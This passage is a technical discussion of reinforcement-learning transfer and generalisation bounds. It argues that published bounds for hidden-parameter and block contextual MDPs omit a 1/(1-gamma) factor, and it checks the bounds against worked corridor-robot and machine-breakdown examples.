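The term $\epsilon_T$ comes from merging observations that lead to different groups, $\epsilon_\theta$ from misjudging the old context, and the last term from the difference between the old and new contexts. That difference must be measured by how much the contexts change the transition probabilities. For example, a robot might merge images of cells 3 and 4, misjudge the slipperiness of its training floor, and then move to a more slippery floor.

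### A missing factor

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues state a transfer bound for hidden-parameter block MDPs with the same ingredients:

$$\epsilon_R + \gamma\big(\epsilon_T + \epsilon_{\theta_i} + \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|_1\big)\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in reward between merged observations. Sodhani and colleagues repeat it for block contextual MDPs. Both versions lack the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front, and without it the bound is false.

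A small example shows that the printed bound is too low. Two rooms have no exit. One gives a reward of 0.50 at every step and the other gives 0.51, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ their values are 50 and 51. An agent that merges the rooms must assign both the same value, so its estimate for at least one of them is off by at least 0.5. Each room leads only back to the merged group, so the transition error is zero, and the printed bound on the total error is only 0.01. The corrected bound is 1.

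The transition terms are also too small. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down and nothing afterwards. In the old instance it never breaks, so its value is 100. In the new one it breaks with probability 0.005 at each step, which lowers its value to 66.9. The two instances differ by 0.01 in their transition probabilities, so the printed bound on the difference in value is 0.5. The actual difference is 33.1, which is within the corrected bound of 49.5.

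The slip probably comes from reading a bound on one step of planning as a bound on values. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues cite Jiang's lecture notes for the inequality, while Sodhani and colleagues cite a lemma in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015). That lemma bounds how much the merged model changes the result of looking one step ahead. Another lemma in the same paper divides by $1-\gamma$ to get the error in the final values, and the transfer bounds omit this division.

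An appendix to the hidden-parameter paper proves a much weaker result than the main text states. If the representation and the context estimate are perfect, both results bound the difference between the optimal values of two instances. With rewards of at most 1, the appendix's bound is $\gamma\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|_1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 200 times the main text's bound when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The missing factor determines whether the guarantee is informative. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 100. It also uses a transition error of 0.01 from merging and a context distance of 0.1.

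| Source of error | Bound as printed | Bound with the missing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Merged observations | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Context distance | 4.95 | 495 |
| Both | 5.4 | 545 |

The printed bound guarantees that values are accurate to within about 5%. The corrected bound is 545, which is uninformative because two values between 0 and 100 can differ by at most 100.

A second gap is that the papers define the distance between contexts using the Wasserstein distance between next states, but their proofs treat it as a bound on differences in probability. Suppose a robot lands on a ledge in one instance and a millimetre further on, over a drop, in the other. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 metres, but the two next-state distributions don't overlap, and the robot may lose all its future reward. Adding the missing factor doesn't fix this. The bound needs either a distance between contexts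 based on differences in probability or an assumption that nearby states have similar values.

### How pessimistic is the corrected bound?

A sharper argument never gives more than the largest possible value. Run the real instance and the model side by side, with the same actions and with chance events matched as closely as possible. If the rewards are correct, the two runs can differ only after they separate, which happens with probability at most $\epsilon = e_P/2$ at each step. If they separate at step $k$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total difference from then on is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up over all steps gives

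$$\sum_{k \ge 1} (1-\epsilon)^{k-1}\,\epsilon\, \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}.$$

For the errors in the table, the bound on the value error is 84.5 out of 100. For the machine that breaks down, the bound is exactly the actual error, 33.1, so no smaller bound can hold for every environment with the same $\epsilon$. The bound guarantees values within 10 of the true ones only if the model misplaces at most about 0.1% of the probability at each step.

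The worst case can still be far from typical. For example, 10% of presses might fail in one corridor and 20% in another. The robot earns at most 1 in total in either corridor, so the same argument limits the difference in value to 0.91, but the actual difference, starting from cell 3, is 0.003. The robot also loses nothing by using the old policy, since A is the best button in both corridors. The bound is much larger because it allows for any slip to ruin the rest of the episode, whereas a robot in the corridor can press again.

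The bound also does not account for a context encoder's ability to identify a new context. Standard and swapped wiring are as far apart as two contexts can be, so a policy built for one has no guarantee under the other. An agent that recognises the new wiring after one press can switch to a suitable policy and avoid most of the loss. Its guarantee would depend on how accurate its model is for the new context, which the distance from an old context does not measure.

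### Errors that training data cannot show

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues say that $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ can be computed over the training environments and therefore don't depend on the task. But they define both as the largest error over all observations, including images from instances the agent has never seen.

The decoder that detects bright patches has zero for both errors in the training corridors, but it takes every cell of the pale yellow corridor for cell 4. If the goal is in cell 3, the robot presses B everywhere in that corridor and never reaches the goal from cell 2. The theorem still holds, because the true $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are large once yellow images are included, but it would be wrong to insert the zeros measured in training.

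So the bound assumes that what held for the training observations also holds for the new ones. The example of pictures P and Q showed that this may not hold when the new images share nothing with the old ones. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues list their reliance on worst-case errors as a limitation and propose using average errors instead. An average over training images would be easier to estimate, but it would still leave out the yellow images.

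### Total samples or number of environments?

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues also claim that their guarantee depends on the total number of samples rather than the number of training environments. They add a third term to the bound for the error from limited data:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2GA}{\delta}}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $A$ is the number of actions, and $n$ is the total number of visits to the least visited group-action pair across all training environments. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. This term includes the factor missing from the others.

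Even in the corridor, with five groups, two buttons, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing this term to 10 takes about 3 million visits to each of the ten group-button combinations. The proof also requires independent samples, which, as the paper notes, agents usually don't get, because consecutive steps of an episode are related.

Merging observations lets an agent learn from less data. Suppose an agent can treat red and blue images of each cell as ten separate groups, with 10,000 visits to each combination of group and action, or merge them into five groups, with 20,000 visits to each combination. In the bound of Jiang and colleagues, with rewards of at most 1, merging reduces the sampling part from 1.83 to 1.22, before both are multiplied by a common factor. If the colours make no difference, merging adds no error. If they make a slight difference, merging still improves the bound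 as long as it adds a transition error of less than about 0.012. With more data, merging reduces the sampling part by less while the error it adds stays the same, so finer groupings become preferable. Jiang and colleagues give a statistical test for choosing between a coarse and a fine grouping, and prove that it does nearly as well as if the quality of each were known.

The benefit of pooling data across environments is less certain, because pooling works only if the environments share the probabilities being estimated. Environments that differ only in wall colour share them, provided the decoder is right, but environments with different hidden dynamics do not. If half the training corridors have swapped wires, A moves right half the time in the pooled counts, which is wrong for both kinds of corridor. More samples make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. An agent has to separate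 the data by context first, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how much data it has for each context.

A result in the paper's appendix bounds the average error over a family of environments, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of environments. The result is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the agent's estimate of every environment's parameter is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. If every error is small, the average is small too, however many environments there are. The result doesn't show that the agent can get an accurate estimate for an environment that wasn't in the training set, which is the difficult part.

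Zhang, Lyle and colleagues make the same claim about total samples for families that vary only in their observations. Their bound on the value of a policy is

$$\frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J_R$ is the largest error in predicted reward, $J_D$ is the largest Wasserstein error in the predicted next code, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's value can change between codes. This version divides the reward error by $1-\gamma$, as it should. They then argue that learning the model is a regression problem, whose error falls roughly with the square root of the total number of samples.

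Standard regression theory bounds the average error on new samples from the training distribution, whereas $J_R$ and $J_D$ are worst cases over all observations. Training on a million images from one red corridor may bring the average error there close to zero without bounding the error in blue corridors.

Suppose 10% of corridors in a family have a feature, such as a mirror on the end wall, that makes the robot fail unless it has trained with that feature. If the experimenter draws the training corridors at random, the chance that none of them has a mirror is 66% with 4 corridors, 35% with 10 and 5% with 29. Training longer in each corridor does not change these probabilities.

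Zhang, Lyle and colleagues argue that a few environments can be enough if invariant causal prediction finds the right variables. The environments then need to be of the right kind rather than numerous, because the training interventions must reveal which variables matter.

### A distance that makes every family smooth

Sodhani and colleagues base their theory on a Lipschitz condition, which requires the rewards and dynamics of two instances to differ by at most a constant times the distance between their contexts. They say that every block contextual MDP satisfies this condition, given the right distance. They propose using the largest difference in rewards plus the largest difference in dynamics, over all states and actions.

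The claim is true of any such distance, but it carries no information about unseen instances because it only bounds the difference between two instances by that same difference. The rooms whose doors each open to a secret sequence of presses are also Lipschitz in this sense, yet the robot learns nothing about the next door by opening one. It can't find out how far a new room is from the old ones without knowing the new room's dynamics, which it is trying to predict.

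The definition also mistakenly omits the discount factor. It is recursive, since the distance between two instances includes the distance between where they lead. For two instances with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 at every step, the distance $d$ would therefore have to satisfy $d = 0.01 + d$, which no finite number does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the equation becomes $d = 0.01 + 0.99d$ and gives $d = 1$, which is exactly the difference between their values.

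The condition becomes informative if someone measures the context independently. Suppose a hidden failure rate lies between 10% and 30%, the task pays up to 1 per step, and each percentage point changes the transition probabilities by a known amount. An experimenter can then space the training floors so that every possible floor is close to one of them. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted error of 10 in the values, the sharper bound requires about 90 floors. A second hidden parameter with the same spacing raises the number to about 8,000. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of training environments again, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of hidden parameters.

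Sodhani and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition to apply a theorem by Xu and Mannor on the gap between training and test error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + M\left(\frac{8t^2\big(K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{\alpha^2 n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of training steps, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $K$ is the number of pieces of size $\epsilon$ needed to cover the state space. The constants $t$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly the data forget where they started.

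For $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the first term below 0.1 requires pieces of size 0.001. A state with two coordinates between 0 and 1 then needs about a million pieces. Keeping the second term below 0.1 takes about 55 billion steps, even with $M$, $t$ and $\alpha$ all equal to 1. Halving the permitted gap multiplies that number by 16.

If the context is part of the state, $K$ must also account for the different contexts, so in the family of secret sequences every room needs its own pieces. The theorem also requires the training data to come from a process that keeps returning to every relevant part of the space. An agent confined to its training instances never visits the others, so the theorem only bounds its error on new data from the training instances.

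### Bounding the prediction error instead

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues also prove a bound on how well a learned model predicts the next code in a new environment. It has the advantage of using an average over the states that the agent visits there, rather than a worst case over every possible observation. Let $\delta$ now be the model's largest error in the training environment, and let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the codes the agent visits in training and those it visits in the new environment. If the dynamics are Lipschitz with constant $L$, the average error in the new environment is at most

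$$\delta + 2LW.$$

The proof pairs each new code with a nearby training code, using the cheapest plan for moving one distribution onto the other. It then follows three steps for each pair:

1. The model's prediction changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two codes.
2. At the training code, the prediction is wrong by at most $\delta$.
3. The true next code also changes by at most $L$ times the distance.

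If a robot's position codes shift by 0.1 cells on average, with $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, its predictions in the new corridor are off by at most 0.21 cells on average. If it trained mostly in cells 3 and 4 and now spends its time in cells 2 and 3, the shift is a whole cell and the bound exceeds 2 cells, which is little use in a five-cell corridor.

The first step needs the learned model to be Lipschitz, but the theorem assumes this only of the true dynamics. A neural network could predict perfectly at every training code while its predictions vary erratically between codes. Limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input would meet the requirement.

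The third step holds only if the encoder works in both environments. In the pale yellow corridor, images of cells 1 and 4 both get the code for cell 4. Pressing A leads to the goal from one of these cells and to cell 2 from the other, so two codes at distance zero lead to different outcomes and no $L$ is large enough. An experimenter could measure $W$ from unlabelled images, but a small $W$ wouldn't show that the codes still mean the same thing. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues say the theorem's requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice.

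A small prediction error doesn't guarantee a small loss of return either. The value bound connects the two through its own constant $L$, the slope of the value function. If the codes for "working" and "broken" in the breakdown example are 1 apart, and the old model values them at 100 and 0, the slope is 100. The Wasserstein error is 0.005, and the bound is 49.5, the same as before. If nearby codes had similar values, with a slope of 1, the bound would be about 0.5. A representation can therefore reduce the effect of the horizon by placing states with very different futures far apart, though mistaking one of those states for the other then adds more to the prediction error.

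### Guarantees that count environments or assume more structure

Other theorists start from the number of environments, or add assumptions about what the environments share. Suppose an experimenter draws $N$ training instances at random and can measure exactly how well each of $P$ candidate policies does in each instance, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard statistical argument shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the best training average is within

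$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2P/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the best candidate's average over the whole family. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, getting within 0.1 takes about 2,100 instances. The 200 levels of the usual Procgen protocol give 0.33. The four training instances that Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues used give 2.3, which is meaningless on this scale. Neural networks can represent far more than 1,000 policies, so the plain argument is weaker still for them. It also needs no assumption about how the instances are related, and stronger guarantees have to come from such assumptions.

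#### Similar environments can still be hard

Close similarity between environments does not guarantee that an agent can efficiently learn a policy that works in all of them. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves this for environments that satisfy "weak proximity", which means they have very similar transitions and rewards and share an optimal policy. In the worst case, no agent can find such a policy efficiently, even if each environment is easy to solve alone and the agent can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

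This is consistent with the transfer bound, which guarantees that a good policy for one instance is good in any sufficiently similar one, because the two results use "similar" in different senses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is useful only when the probabilities differ by at most a few thousandths, and instances can look alike at every step while differing by more than that. Each instance may also have several optimal policies, and an agent that finds one has no assurance that it is the one the instances share. However, Malik and colleagues prove that a stricter condition, "strong proximity", makes efficient generalisation possible.

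#### Good on average, but not everywhere

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines what training on sampled environments can achieve. If the agent must commit to a policy before interacting with the target environment, the best general guarantee is near-optimal performance on average over the distribution of environments. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this guarantee.

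A policy can have the best possible average performance and still fail every time in some environments. Suppose 90% of corridors have standard wiring and the robot has exactly two presses to get from cell 3 to the goal. Always pressing A succeeds in those corridors and fails in the other 10%. No policy has a better average, because a robot that detects the swapped wires on its first press has too few presses left to reach the goal.

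If the agent can keep learning in the target environment, Ye and colleagues prove that, in the long run, pre-training improves its regret by at most a constant factor. The benefit is greater early on. For a limited number of episodes, they give an algorithm whose regret depends on the complexity of the distribution of environments rather than on the number of states and actions. For example, a robot that knows there are only two possible wirings needs to distinguish two cases, however many cells the corridor has. Because these results assume the agent learns in the target environment, they support pre-training as a way to adapt faster but don't guarantee zero-shot success.

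#### Transferring a decoder to new dynamics

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can reuse a representation under a stronger assumption. They study low-rank MDPs, where the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(x' \mid x,a) = \varphi(x,a) \cdot \mu(x').$$

Both factors are lists of $d$ numbers, and $d$ is much smaller than the number of observations. Block MDPs are a special case in which $\varphi(x,a)$ can have one entry for each pair of latent state and action, with a 1 for the current pair and 0 elsewhere. The matching entry of $\mu(x')$ is then the probability of moving to the latent state behind $x'$, multiplied by the probability that this state emits $x'$. The corridor has five cells and two buttons, so $d$ is at most 10 however many images there are.

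The source and target tasks share $\varphi$, which in a block MDP means they share a decoder, but $\mu$ can differ. For every next observation, the target's $\mu$ must be a linear combination of the source tasks' $\mu$. A robot that trained with both wirings could transfer its representation to a corridor where each press follows one wiring or the other at random, because the corridor's transition probabilities are a mixture of the ones it trained on. If the robot had trained only with standard wiring, a corridor with swapped wiring would violate the condition.

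Agarwal and colleagues show that an agent can learn a representation that works in the target task if it can sample the outcome of any action from any observation in the source tasks. Learning the target task then takes almost as little data as if the agent had been given the correct features. They also prove lower bounds for agents that lack this access to the source tasks. A simulator can provide such access, but a physical robot generally can't be placed in any chosen situation.

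The condition on $\mu$ also rules out new appearances. If an image has zero probability in every source task, every linear combination gives it zero probability in the target. The theorem therefore covers targets with new dynamics only if their images are familiar, which excludes the pale yellow corridor.

#### Extrapolating from one context

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), Chapman and colleagues go furthest in reducing the number of training contexts. They assume that the agent observes the context and that the rewards and transitions change smoothly with it. Their method uses the dynamics at a training context and the rate at which those dynamics change with the context. They prove that this gives a first-order approximation to the value function that an agent would learn from many contexts. For deterministic control tasks,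 they use this for data augmentation, adding artificial transitions for nearby contexts to the training data.

The machine that breaks down has a value of 66.9 when its breakdown probability is 0.005. To a first-order approximation, each increase of 0.001 in that probability lowers the value by about 4.4.

| New breakdown probability | True value | Error if the agent reuses the old value | Error if it also uses the slope |
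|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 62.7 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.015 | 40.2 | 26.7 | 17.6 |

Using the slope removes most of the error near the training context. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance from that context, so the advantage shrinks farther away. No method could avoid this using only the value and slope at one point, because many curves have the same value and slope at that point but differ elsewhere.

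If the wiring is swapped, the agent has no gradient to follow. It also has none if it can't observe the context, unless it first infers the context, and the error in that estimate would then add to the approximation error.
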